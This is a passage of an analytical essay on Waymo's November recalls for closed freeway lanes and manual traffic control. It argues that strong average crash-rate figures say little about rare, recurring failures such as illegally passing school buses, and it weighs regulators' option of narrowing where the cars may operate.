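On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One is for the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other is for intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished updating its cars for that problem on 6 November. This second recall followed a collision, which *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway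 Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes briefly. A car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer. If the car moved because the officer was out of sight, the fault would resemble the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded what it had recorded about the pedestrian.

### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo usually responds to criticism by citing its crash record. It says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) also reported the 95% figure in September.

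These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Over the miles studied, that is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The two percentages don't conflict, because one counts serious crashes and the other covers a broader range. The result may not apply everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports an exception in Austin.

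Fifty million miles is enough to compare crashes but not deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause 0.6 deaths on average over that distance, and more than half the time they would cause none. Crash counts also leave out other kinds of harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

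So the average is good, and probably very good for injuries, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the cars handle school buses, because they meet so few of them. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, for a total of 10,000 encounters. If it illegally passes one bus in 20, it commits 500 violations. If one violation in 1,000 ends with a car hitting a child, the expected number of children hit is 0.5. At Waymo's rate in the insurance institute's study, the same fleet would have 128 crashes of all kinds. Another half a crash would raise the average by only 0.4%, too little for anyone to notice, even though the school district would have seen all 500 violations.

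Human drivers also pass school buses. On 12 January, a Waymo car and five vehicles driven by people passed the bus in Austin. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall, and its cars may be no worse. That would be a fair defence of the cars against a ban. It is a weaker defence of a known fault, which should be compared with the same cars after a repair, because a company can repair thousands of cars in a fortnight and nobody can correct thousands of drivers that quickly.

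A failure that returns after a repair also shows how well the company finds causes and checks its fixes, which crash rates don't measure. This matters more as the fleet grows, because Waymo will meet new situations in new cities and have to find and repair faults that aren't in its present record. One recurrence could be bad luck, but failures at closed lanes in April, May, October and November suggest that Waymo didn't test its repairs on enough kinds of lane closure.

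Regulators can narrow the operational design domain to exclude the situation where the cars keep failing, rather than trust the average or take every car off the road. California did this when it closed the freeways to Waymo but left open the city streets, where most of the evidence for the cars' safety presumably comes from. Texas made a similar request. Waymo would have lost a small share of its trips by pausing around schools during the hours when buses load, and a low crash rate on other streets at other times was no reason to think the pause was unnecessary.
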